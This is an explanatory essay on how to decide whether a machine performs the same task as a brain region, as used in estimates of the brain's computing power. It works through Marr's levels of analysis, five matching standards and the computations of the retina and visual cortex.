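# Defining when a machine performs the same task as a brain region

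## Why estimates of the brain's computing power need a definition of the same task

An estimate of the brain's computing power is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations per second a machine would need to perform the mental tasks that a human brain performs. Some researchers take a part of the brain that a machine can already imitate, count the machine's operations, and scale the count up to the whole brain. They usually use either the retina (the nerve tissue at the back of the eye) or the visual cortex (the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes).

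Estimating the brain's computing power by comparing a brain region with a machine assumes that both do the same task, but it is hard to say when they do. From 2010 to 2017, for example, an annual contest had programs sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25% over those years, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes the first program to beat a trained person, with an error rate of 4.94% against 5.1%. It is unclear whether such a program does the same task as the visual cortex.

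Its builders warned that a better score on this one dataset does not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The human score is also an odd baseline. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) took the 5.1% from a single annotator, who had practised on ImageNet pictures and worked from a screen with 13 example images beside each category name. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong. Telling apart 120 breeds of dog with the help of example images is a real visual task, but it is not much like everyday tasks such as finding a door handle. The answer key also contains errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12% of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

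Whether a program performs the same task as a brain region matters a lot to someone who wants to estimate the brain's computing power by counting the program's operations, but not much to an engineer who wants to sort photographs.

### The functional method

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, calls this kind of comparison the functional method. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used it long before. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in an image. The retina seems to make a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. Moravec then multiplies by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size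 to the retina's, to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's sum has no term for how much of the retina's job the robot program covers, or for how well the program does it. He took edges and motion to be the whole job and the program to be good enough at it, so both terms silently equal one. Carlsmith's calculation from the visual cortex puts them in. As a formula:

**whole-brain FLOP/s = (machine FLOP/s × human-level factor) ÷ (coverage fraction × region's share of the brain)**

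A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The human-level factor is how many times its present computing power the machine would need to do the task as well as people do. The coverage fraction is the share of the region's processing capacity that the machine's task represents.

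With invented round numbers:

(10⁹ FLOP/s × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10¹² FLOP/s

In this example, the machine runs on 10⁹ FLOP/s and would need ten times that to do as well as a person. Its task takes up a tenth of the region's capacity, and the region is a tenth of the brain. So 10¹⁰ FLOP/s would match a hundredth of what the brain does, and the estimate for the whole brain is a hundred times higher, or 10¹² FLOP/s. If the task is instead assumed to take up only a thousandth of the region's capacity, the estimate rises to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s without any new measurement.

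Three of the four terms move with the definition of the task:

- **Machine FLOP/s.** Naming the main object in a picture is cheap. Finding and locating every object in it is not: Carlsmith compares two networks, both designed for efficiency, of which the one that locates objects needs about 300 times as many operations per image as the one that only names them.
- **Human-level factor.** A program can equal people on the contest's photographs and fall well short on photographs from elsewhere, so the factor depends on which pictures count.
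- **Coverage fraction.** This is a ratio of one task to everything the region does, and it has no value until someone has said what both of those are.

Anatomy mostly determines the region's share of the brain, but the estimate also depends on what researchers choose to measure. Carlsmith counts neurons and estimates that the visual cortex makes up very roughly 1–10% of the brain. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, uses volume and estimates about 20%.

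The three terms must also use the same definition of the task. A broader task takes more computation and covers more of what the region does, so if both rise in proportion, the estimate doesn't change. But if an estimator counts only the computation needed to name objects and credits the machine with everything the visual cortex does, the estimate of the brain's computing power will be far too low.

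Drexler expresses the same method as a comparison of two fractions: the share of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s computer that the machine's task uses, and the share of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need for that task. If the second fraction is a hundred times the first, the computer has a hundred times the brain's capacity. Drexler likes this form because he can treat the brain as a black box and doesn't have to equate a synapse with a logic operation. But he concedes that "no actual neural system performs the same task as a machine", so the second fraction describes a hypothetical system, and all the vagueness of the comparison lies in estimating that fraction.

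### What an image classifier computes

The machines in these comparisons are mostly convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image. A filter is a small grid of numbers, for example three by three for each of the three colour channels, which makes 27. At every position, the network multiplies those 27 numbers by the 27 pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that this part of the image resembles the filter's pattern. Passing 32 such filters over an image 224 pixels square takes about 87 million multiplications and additions.

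That is one layer. The next layer runs its own filters over the first layer's sums, and so on through perhaps dozens of layers, until the last one produces a score for each category. Training sets the filters, rather than a programmer, by adjusting them until the scores are right. Many filters in the early layers end up detecting edges, and units in later layers detect features such as curves.

A forward pass is one run of the network from pixels to scores, and its operations are easy to count. EfficientNet-B2, the efficient network that Carlsmith uses, needs about a billion operations per forward pass and gets about 95% of ImageNet pictures right within five guesses. He converts this to operations per second by running the network ten times a second, because people can recognise about ten images in that time. Even the "per second" in the machine's FLOP/s therefore depends on a decision about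 what the human task is.

The count covers running a network but not training it. One well-known classifier takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label an image and took about 10¹⁹ to train. The count also leaves out memory and the movement of data, which Carlsmith assumes are sufficient. In practice, they often run short before computing power does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) points to memory bandwidth and the links between processors as the main bottlenecks in simulations of neurons.

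### The retina and the visual cortex

Neurons signal to each other mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, a spike travels down the axon, the long fibre that leads away from the cell body. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells, where the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons and roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

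The retina has five main kinds of neuron. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed the wide-spreading horizontal cells and the narrower bipolar cells behind them. Amacrine cells make sideways connections among these, and ganglion cells receive the resulting signals. Only the ganglion cells, which number about a million, send fibres out of the eye. These fibres make up the optic nerve.

The retina's layout makes its task easier to define. Light goes in and spikes come out along a million fibres, so whatever the retina contributes to vision must be in those spikes. A machine that performs the same task must therefore reproduce them, though how accurately is open to debate.

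The visual cortex has no such clear boundary. Signals from the optic nerve pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, where many neurons respond to lines and edges at particular angles. From V1, a chain of areas called the ventral stream runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Neuroscientists link this chain to recognising objects. In the traditional account, V4 processes colours and curves, and IT processes whole objects at a late stage. Other areas branch off, including V5, which is sensitive to motion.

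Researchers first compared the visual cortex to convolutional networks because both detect edges first, then curves, then objects. But signals in the cortex also travel from later areas back to earlier ones, and even V1 receives information about context and attention along with visual input from the eye. Researchers estimating the brain's computing power therefore cannot define a region's task simply by listing its inputs and outputs. They have to choose a task, and for the visual cortex they have generally chosen object recognition because the networks were good at it.

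### What the estimates are for, and how much weight they bear

People made these estimates mainly to forecast when AI could match people. Moravec held that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Carlsmith accepts the objection that hardware is no use without the right software, but points out that the computing needed to train a network is related to the computing needed to run it, so a figure for the brain can still inform a forecast. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was building such a forecast at the time, known as Biological Anchors.

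Cotra's forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress rather than to the brain figures. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make computing go about 30% further each year, but the real rate was about 200%. Effective computing for AI has grown 10.7-fold a year, so if training needs rise in proportion to the brain figure, a tenfold error in that figure shifts a forecast by only about a year.

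A forecaster can therefore use a fairly loose definition of the task, but other users need a tighter one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) converts projected chip capacity into a number of AI systems with traits such as agency and personality. Because this involves dividing total capacity by the computing allotted to each system, a tenfold increase in that allotment cuts the number of systems the chips could run by a factor of ten.

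Carlsmith set out to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. This number may be higher than the minimum needed. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

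Those conclusions rest mostly on a different approach, which he calls the mechanistic method. It starts from neurons and synapses, estimates how many operations it would take to model each spike's effect and each neuron's firing, and adds them up, giving a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gave the functional method less weight for three reasons. Nobody knows how many FLOP/s it would take to fully replicate the chosen functions. Nobody understands well enough what the visual cortex is doing. And the retina differs from the rest of the brain (for instance, it changes less with experience), so scaling up from it is risky.

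Only the last of these would remain if the task were perfectly defined, because the other two are largely complaints that it isn't. The mechanistic method partly shares this problem, because deciding which details of a neuron a model may leave out requires knowing what the circuit is for, and that is mostly unknown outside the parts of the brain closest to the senses and the muscles. Carlsmith still took the functional estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is not much too low. Some retinal estimates pointed higher, and he trusted those even less.

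## Five standards for saying that a machine does a region's job

People who disagree about whether a machine does a brain region's job are often describing the job at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the book *Vision*, distinguished three levels at which one can understand any device that processes information:

- **Computational theory:** what the device computes, and why that is the right thing to compute.
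- **Representation and algorithm:** how the device encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- **Hardware implementation:** the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those conditions define addition. The register uses the algorithm children learn at school, writing the numbers in decimal, adding from the right and carrying. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm, and then the two differ only in hardware. A register that added in binary would share only the computational theory with the child.

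The number of levels is partly a matter of taste. In an earlier paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr counted four, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware.

His account of the retina shows how much depends on the level. In this account, the retina mainly applies a filter that makes edges easy to find. The filter blurs the image slightly to remove detail below a chosen size, then takes the second derivative of brightness, which measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. For example, a row of six pixels might have brightnesses 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. Without the blurring, the filter adds each inner pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself, which gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The edge lies where these values cross from positive to negative. In symbols, the filtered image is ∇²G \* I, where I is the image, G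 is the blur, ∇² is the second derivative in two dimensions and \* means sliding the filter across the image. Separate ganglion cells carry the positive and negative values.

He accepted this formula as an adequate description of what the retina does, though he knew that the retina also turns light into nerve signals and copes with a huge range of brightness. A silicon chip of the time computed the same filter at television speed. So if the retina's job is to compute the formula, engineers had built a machine that did that job by the early 1980s. He admitted that the formula would not satisfy a physiologist, who wants to know how the cells produce the result. Moravec's estimate depends on a similar choice.

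### The five standards

A matching standard is a rule for deciding whether a machine does the same job as a brain region. People who compare machines with brains use at least five, often without saying which one.

| Standard | What the machine must match | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of correct answers on a benchmark | Computational theory, on a sample of inputs |
| Behaviour | The answer to each input, including the wrong answers | Computational theory, with indirect evidence about the algorithm |
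| Response | The recorded activity of the region's neurons | Mostly representation |
| Mechanism | The internal parts and the steps they carry out | Algorithm, plus however much of the hardware one insists on |
| Replacement | Everything the region sends to the rest of the brain | Computational theory, in the signal format of the brain's hardware |

Errors are evidence about the algorithm because, as Marr pointed out, different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain doesn't use it, so they replaced it with one that fitted the evidence better, without changing their theory of what the brain computes.

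In practice, a machine that meets the accuracy standard often partly meets the behaviour standard too. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) notes that networks trained only to score well on ImageNet make many, but not all, of the same mistakes as people.

Under the response standard, a model must predict how neurons respond to stimuli not used to fit it. Researchers usually score the model by the share of the repeatable variation in those responses that it predicts. The score is evidence about how the region represents the stimuli, but Marr urged extreme caution in inferring an algorithm from neural recordings, particularly before anyone has worked out what the region needs to represent.

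The replacement standard comes from attempts to define what it means to understand a system. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes one definition, by which someone understands a brain region when they can specify its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it. Retinal implants are an early, crude attempt at such a replacement.

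The standards in the table make different demands and don't run from lax to strict. A replacement part must send the right signal down every fibre at the right moment, but it can use any internal mechanism to do so. A faithful model of a region's mechanism might run a thousand times too slowly on a laptop to serve as a replacement.

### A calculator and a lookup table

Suppose a person multiplies 47 by 36 on paper by adding 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410 to get 1,692. A working calculator gives the same answer, so it meets the accuracy standard. It fails the behaviour standard because it never makes the mistakes people make, such as getting 1,652 by forgetting to carry the 4 from 7 × 6. An engineer could program in these mistakes, but that would add computation and make the machine worse at multiplying.

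The calculator also shows how an estimate that relies on accuracy alone can go wrong. If the multiplication takes the person ten seconds and occupies a tenth of the brain, the calculator matches that tenth with one operation in ten seconds, or 0.1 FLOP/s. An estimator who assumes that multiplying uses all the capacity of that tenth would then put the whole brain at 1 FLOP/s. The calculator does multiply as well as the person, but the coverage fraction is wrong because the neurons used for multiplying could do much more.

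The philosopher of mind Ned Block invented a harder case. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a set time, such as an hour, then guesses which is which. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block observes that only a finite number of messages can fit into an hour of typing. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every possible opening message and write one sensible reply to each, perhaps the reply that Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles would give. Under each reply they would list everything the judge might type next, again with one reply each, and so on until the hour runs out. The machine only has to find the conversation so far in this tree and print the next stored line. Block writes that it would have "the intelligence of a jukebox", even though it would do as well as Aunt Bubbles in the test.

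A lookup table would work for vision too. A colour picture 224 pixels square, with 256 levels in each of three colour channels, can take about 10^362,500 forms. A table that held a person's answer to each of them would meet the accuracy and behaviour standards. If it also held the response of every neuron, it would meet the response standard. To meet the replacement standard, it would need an entry for every history of inputs, just as Block's tree has one for every conversation, and a device to send the stored spikes on time. Only the mechanism standard excludes the table. The table would need almost no FLOP/s, because looking up an entry involves hardly any arithmetic.

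Block agrees that the conversation machine is far too big to exist. This doesn't weaken the argument, which is about the definition of intelligence, because a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. Someone estimating the brain's computing power can exclude the machine, because an estimate of the hardware needed only has to consider machines that could be built.

Small lookup tables do exist, though. One with 10,000 entries covers every product of two whole numbers below 100, and people who multiply on paper use a memorised table for single digits. Because such tables replace arithmetic with memory, a FLOP/s figure based only on inputs and outputs also needs a memory limit.

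Block's earlier paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block's view does not require a human mechanism. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. An estimator could likewise rule out giant lookup tables without requiring the machine to work as the brain does.

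### A chip that fits several descriptions

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely, as if it were a brain. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used the 6502, and Atari's games console used an almost identical chip. Enthusiasts had imaged the 6502 under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulation good enough to run games such as *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*.

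Engineers describe this chip at several levels. Transistors make up logic gates, which combine ones and zeros by simple rules. Gates make up adders, and adders form part of the arithmetic logic unit. The chip uses that unit as it repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. All of these descriptions are true at once, and each is a set of states with rules for moving between them, so each could be called the chip's algorithm.

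Standard methods from neuroscience found plenty of structure in the chip but did not recover this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and the remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. A few of these 385 do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that Donkey Kong happens to need, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Other transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual cortex might, although their role was not directly related to brightness.

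The result is a reason not to treat a good match to recorded activity as proof of having found the mechanism. It is less clear how far the result applies to brains. The simulation covered only the games' start-up, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from processors. But they also note that the chip should be easier to analyse than a brain, because it has a single type of transistor and no random noise, and experimenters can reach every part of it.

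Estimating computing power is difficult because the levels take very different amounts of computation to reproduce. The 6502 ran at about a million clock ticks per second and took several ticks per instruction, so a program that imitates it instruction by instruction must process a few hundred thousand instructions per second. A simulation that updates all 3,510 transistors only once per tick makes about 3.5 billion updates per second, roughly 10,000 times as many, to run the same game. A new chip that put the same signals on the same pins at the same times could replace the old one, regardless of which level its designers had copied or whether they had copied any.

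### The argument that the brain has no single algorithm

Carlsmith uses the 6502 in an argument against asking how many FLOP/s it would take to run "the brain's algorithm". Laid out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone can count the operations in an algorithm once they have specified its states and the rules for moving between them.
2. A physical system can fit many such specifications at once, as the 6502 does.
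3. The specifications call for different numbers of operations, even when they all perform the task equally well.
4. Performance on the task therefore can't pick out one of them as the right one, and nobody has proposed another criterion that picks one out without an arbitrary choice.
5. So "the FLOP/s needed to run the brain's algorithm" does not refer to a single number.

The argument does not depend on brains being messier than computers, because even a brain with a clean boundary between algorithm and hardware could have several levels of algorithm above that boundary, as the chip does.

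The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Carlsmith defends by trying out the obvious criteria. He judges them with a test borrowed from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which he calls One-FLOP-per-FLOP. Under this test, a good method for measuring the brain's capacity should also give the right answer for a computer. For a V100, a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it should give 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

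One standard requires the machine to copy the region's lowest level of algorithm. But it is hard to say where that level lies in a brain, or whether ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane) are above or below it. The standard also fails Christiano's test if the lowest level in a V100 is its transistors, because simulating those would take far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

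Copying the highest level has the opposite problem. Suppose a high-level description of the brain covers only how it divides work between its two hemispheres. A program could keep that division but do the work within each hemisphere as efficiently as possible, using methods that have nothing to do with neurons. Applied to a V100 running a wasteful program, the same approach could give a figure well below 10¹⁴.

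The remaining option is to list the features the machine must share with the brain. The list could, for example, include neuron-like units, realistic wiring and all-or-nothing spikes, but leave out ion channels. This produces a number, but Carlsmith can't see what would justify choosing that list over another.

Some of the experts he consulted took a similar view. According to his notes, Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith denied that any one description of the brain's computations is privileged. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta goes further. She sees rival frameworks for the brain as different sets of simplifying assumptions, none intrinsically more realistic than the others, according to *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, a review of her book.

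If the argument is right, it mainly weakens the mechanism standard. It also affects the response standard wherever the recorded neurons are internal to the region, because someone has to decide which activity counts and in how much detail. An estimator who uses only inputs and outputs avoids the problem. Carlsmith does this, partly because a forecaster of AI has no reason to care whether the AI resembles a brain, and partly because the networks in functional estimates weren't designed to satisfy a particular test of resemblance. The drawback is that his figures don't give a minimum, which depends on how efficient algorithms can get. We can learn little about that from studying the brain.

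### Two ways to choose a level

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, suggested a constraint to Carlsmith that might narrow the choice. Every state of the machine's algorithm must correspond to some state of the brain, and the machine must move between its states as the brain moves between the corresponding ones. The hemisphere trick does not meet this constraint, because a maximally efficient program would presumably pass through states with no counterpart in a brain.

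Carlsmith thinks something along these lines might work, but he has three worries. The standard has to specify how exact the correspondence must be, though he grants that any definition of task performance needs a similar decision. It may require such a detailed emulation that the standard fails Christiano's test. And whether a machine qualifies may depend on which operations count as basic, because a basic operation has no inner steps to compare.

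The last worry is serious because whether a calculator passes depends on which operations count as basic. If multiplication is basic, the calculator has two relevant states, the problem and the answer. The person has the same two in the same order, so the calculator passes. If multiplication is not basic, the calculator fails because its binary steps match nothing in the person's head. Whether Block's table passes also depends on whether looking up an entry counts as one step.

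Cao and Yamins offer a more developed reply, which starts from a rule by the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. Under this rule, a model explains a system only if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the relations among those variables correspond to real causal relations. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) remarks that the rule may be too restrictive for computational neuroscience because it seems to require a fairly direct match between parts. Cao and Yamins keep the idea but add two requirements.

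The first added requirement is that the model must run. It has to take the same kind of input as the real system, such as the pixels of an image, and perform the task on new examples. This sets a minimum level of detail. A diagram with one box for V4 and another for IT, for example, leaves out too much to recognise anything.

Cao and Yamins also require researchers to map the model onto a brain in the same way that they map one animal's brain onto another's. No two monkeys have identical brains, so neuroscientists already need rules for deciding when an area in one corresponds to an area in the other. For V4 and IT, they often try to reproduce the activity of each neuron in one animal as a weighted sum of the activity of neurons in the other. Under Cao and Yamins's standard, the mapping from a model to a brain can be as flexible as the mapping between animals, but not more flexible.

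Together these requirements exclude some models that perform very well. A network with a single enormous layer can approximate anything a many-layered network does, but no one could match it to the successive areas of a visual system the way they match one monkey's visual areas to another's. A seven-layer network trained to reproduce the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron predicts that output well, but its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. Block's table would presumably fail for the same reason. Convolutional networks for object recognition meet the requirements much better, because their early, middle and late layers resemble early, middle and late visual areas. Cao and Yamins concede that the match is imperfect and that a complete model will probably need feedback connections.

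Cao and Yamins also give a reason to think some levels of description are better than others. Engineers can describe a digital chip in ones and zeros even though its voltages vary continuously, because at safe clock speeds the voltages always settle into one state or the other. The digital description is simple, and engineers can use it without tracking the voltages. This stops being true if the chip runs too fast. Cao and Yamins suspect that firing rates are a comparable level for fast object recognition. But they doubt that brains have anything like Marr's middle level, if that means a short algorithm whose steps make intuitive sense.

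Cao and Yamins choose the least detailed level that still accounts for a particular capacity. This is a good answer to the charge that every choice of level is arbitrary, but it doesn't give a single FLOP/s figure for the brain, because the level depends on the capacity and on how precisely someone wants to reproduce it. They say a model good enough for average accuracy may not be able to predict which images people get wrong. This fits what Cao told Carlsmith, that there is no privileged description. Their criteria could support one FLOP/s figure for recognising objects at a glance and a different one for another job of the same neurons.

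### Matching responses in the retina and in the cortex

The response standard means different things for the retina and the visual cortex. The retina contributes to vision only through its spikes, so matching them is nearly an input-output standard, and close to the replacement standard too. The machine can produce the spikes in any way, and it needs no counterpart to the bipolar or amacrine cells unless researchers also record from those.

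Most recordings from the visual cortex capture an intermediate stage of the computation. Activity in V4 is an output if the region in question is V4, but an intermediate state if the region is the whole ventral stream. Requiring a model of object recognition to match V4 therefore means requiring it to reach the right answer through something like the brain's own representation. Matching recordings from IT is closer to an output standard because IT is near the end of the stream, though it too supports many different uses of vision.

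The standard for a match is also looser in the cortex than in the retina. Cao and Yamins think it possible that for every neuron in one animal's retina, another animal of the same species has a single neuron that responds in almost the same way. If so, we can reasonably expect a model of the retina to reproduce the responses of individual cells. In V4 and IT, where experience shapes the neurons, they expect only weighted sums of many cells to correspond across animals.

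An estimate based on matching the retina's spikes counts the computation needed to produce those spikes by any method. An estimate that applies the same standard to V4 also includes the computation needed to produce intermediate states, even though another machine might recognise objects without them.

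## What the retina computes besides edges and motion

Researchers disagree about how to describe the signals the retina sends to the brain. Moravec used the narrowest description, in which the ganglion cells signal edges and simple motion.

The claim that the retina computes edges is based on the centre-surround cell. A cell's receptive field is the patch of the image in which light can change how fast the cell fires. In an ON cell, light on a small disc at the centre of this field raises the firing rate, and light on the surrounding ring lowers it. Roughly, the cell subtracts the average brightness of the ring from the brightness of the disc. On an evenly lit wall of brightness 50, the difference is 0 and the cell fires at its resting rate. If half of the ring falls on a dark patch of brightness 10, the ring's average drops to 30, the difference rises to 20, and the cell fires faster. OFF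 cells fire faster when the disc is darker than the ring. A sheet of such cells computes something close to Marr's edge filter.

This arrangement also reduces repetition, because neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) examines the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that the retina's function is to remove this repetition. The hypothesis fit only some cells. Researchers in Göttingen projected natural photographs onto pieces of retina and moved the images as eye movements would. Some classes of ganglion cell fired separately, as the hypothesis predicts. Others tended to fire together when high contrast or certain directions of motion appeared, according to the Bernstein Network's *Jointly active when it matters* (2025).

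### Rectification

Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, argue from anatomy that the vertebrate retina must do more than adapt to light and sharpen the image. It has at least 50 types of cell, while the horseshoe crab does both of these tasks within its layer of photoreceptors (light-sensitive cells) alone. They propose that most types of ganglion cell extract a specific feature of the scene, such as a moving object, and discard the rest.

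Most of the circuits in their review depend on rectification, which means passing on increases in a signal but not decreases. Suppose a pattern of fine black and white bars shifts sideways by one bar, so that five spots inside a receptive field brighten by 40 and five others dim by 40. A cell that adds up these changes gets 200 − 200 = 0 and doesn't react. But if each spot has its own bipolar cell that transmits only increases, the ganglion cell gets 200, and it gets 200 again when the bars shift back.

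Y cells are ganglion cells that fire whenever a fine texture moves within their receptive field, regardless of the pattern or direction. The bipolar cells that feed them respond only briefly to a change, so a still texture has little effect. Enroth-Cugell and Robson described Y cells in cats in 1966, and others have since found them in many species. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* describes similar nonlinear summation in marmosets.

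A related step helps the retina detect light in near-darkness. A rod, the type of photoreceptor that works in dim light, produces a signal of about a millivolt when it absorbs a single photon, but every rod also produces noise constantly. If a bipolar cell added up the signals from its tens of rods, the noise would drown out the signal from a single photon. In mice, the synapse between each rod and the bipolar cell blocks signals below a threshold before the cell adds them up. This discards 50–75% of the real photon signals, but it removes so much noise that detection improves.

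### Moving objects and moving eyes

Eyes are never quite still, so the whole image constantly jitters across the retina. Object-motion cells stay silent during this jitter but fire when a patch in the centre of their receptive field moves differently from the background. The centre of the circuit resembles a Y cell's. Wide-spreading amacrine cells detect motion in a broad region around the centre and inhibit the terminals of the bipolar cells in the centre. When the two regions move together, the inhibition arrives at the same time as the excitation and cancels it, but the excitation gets through when only the centre moves.

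Researchers have studied these cells in salamanders, mice and rabbits. The cells resemble the "bug perceivers" that a 1959 paper reported in frogs. In mice, they stay completely silent during scenes that imitate the animal's own movement through its surroundings. *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features* (Roska and Meister, 2014) lists the broad thorny cell as a plausible counterpart in macaques.

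Direction-selective cells fire when something moves one way across their receptive field and stay nearly silent when it moves the opposite way. Researchers have studied them most in rabbits and mice. Movement across a tenth of the receptive field can be enough to produce this difference. The classic explanation is that each small part of the receptive field receives excitation from one spot and delayed inhibition from a spot to one side. An object coming from the inhibitory side triggers the inhibition first, but the delay makes it arrive at the same time as the excitation and cancel it. An object coming from the other side triggers the excitation first, and the inhibition arrives too late to cancel it. Starburst amacrine cells supply the inhibition.

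Another type of retinal cell, found in mice, detects approach. It fires strongly when a dark spot expands, as the image of an approaching object does, but not when the spot moves sideways. OFF bipolar cells, which respond to dimming, excite it, and ON bipolar cells, which respond to brightening, inhibit it through an amacrine cell. A dark spot moving sideways dims the image at its front edge and brightens it at its back edge, so excitation and inhibition balance. An expanding dark spot has no brightening edge to trigger the inhibition. Frogs have a different approach detector, whose cells fire in synchronised oscillations when a large dark patch expands. When experimenters suppressed the oscillations with drugs, the frogs no longer tried to escape.

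During a saccade, a rapid jump of the eye from one point to another, the image sweeps across the retina for tens of milliseconds. Amacrine cells that respond to this global motion strongly inhibit many types of ganglion cell. People also perceive little during saccades, which Gollisch and Meister attribute at least partly to the retina. In salamanders, a sudden shift in the outer part of the image causes some ganglion cells that mainly signal dimming to signal brightening instead for a fraction of a second. The purpose of this switch is still unclear.

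### Prediction and spike timing

Photoreceptors take several tens of milliseconds to respond fully, even in daylight, and a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres in that time. Salamander ganglion cells partly make up for this delay. When an object moves steadily across the retina, the wave of activity among these cells is at the object's true position or along its leading edge instead of lagging behind.

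The retina can anticipate a moving object's position without calculating its trajectory. Receptive fields are wide, so the object starts to excite cells that are still ahead of it. Each cell is sensitive at first, but its response quickly lowers its sensitivity, which silences the cells behind the object. This method fails for low-contrast objects and works only over a limited range of speeds. When the object turns sharply, the activity continues along the old path for a few tens of milliseconds before shifting to the new one.

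When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells also fire a burst at the moment the next flash was due. Recordings from the brains of many species, including humans, show a similar response. In the retina, the response requires both ON and OFF signals to reach the ganglion cell, but it doesn't require inhibition from amacrine cells. One model attributes the burst to an oscillation inside the retina that synchronizes with the flashes and continues after they stop. According to another, the combination of ON and OFF signals is enough to explain much of the burst.

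Retinal ganglion cells can also encode an image in the timing of their spikes. When a new image appears, one type of salamander ganglion cell fires a short burst almost regardless of what the image contains. The burst comes early if the receptive field has turned dark, late if it has turned bright, and in between if it contains both dark and bright areas. The timing differs because ON bipolar cells respond more slowly than OFF bipolar cells. The order of the bursts stays the same when the contrast of the whole image changes. The archerfish retina also transmits much of the relevant information in the first burst after a saccade, but it isn't known whether it uses the same circuit.

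A machine that only matched average firing rates over a tenth of a second or so could miss this code entirely.

### Adaptation to light

The light around an animal varies by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, according to Gollisch and Meister, while a spiking neuron's output covers only about two. The retina compensates by lowering its sensitivity in proportion to the average light level. Suppose a patch has a brightness of 120 against a background of 100. The difference divided by the background is 0.2. In light a thousand times stronger, the figures are 120,000 and 100,000, and the result is still 0.2. The ganglion cells therefore signal roughly how reflective objects are, whatever the strength of the lighting.

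According to Rivlin-Etzion, Grimes and Rieke (2018), in *Flexible Neural Hardware Supports Dynamic Computations in Retina*, a ganglion cell in starlight can fire when just one of the thousands of rods in its receptive field absorbs a single photon. If the cell stayed that sensitive as the light increased, it would have to fire about a thousand times a second when each rod was absorbing one photon per second, which is still dim light.

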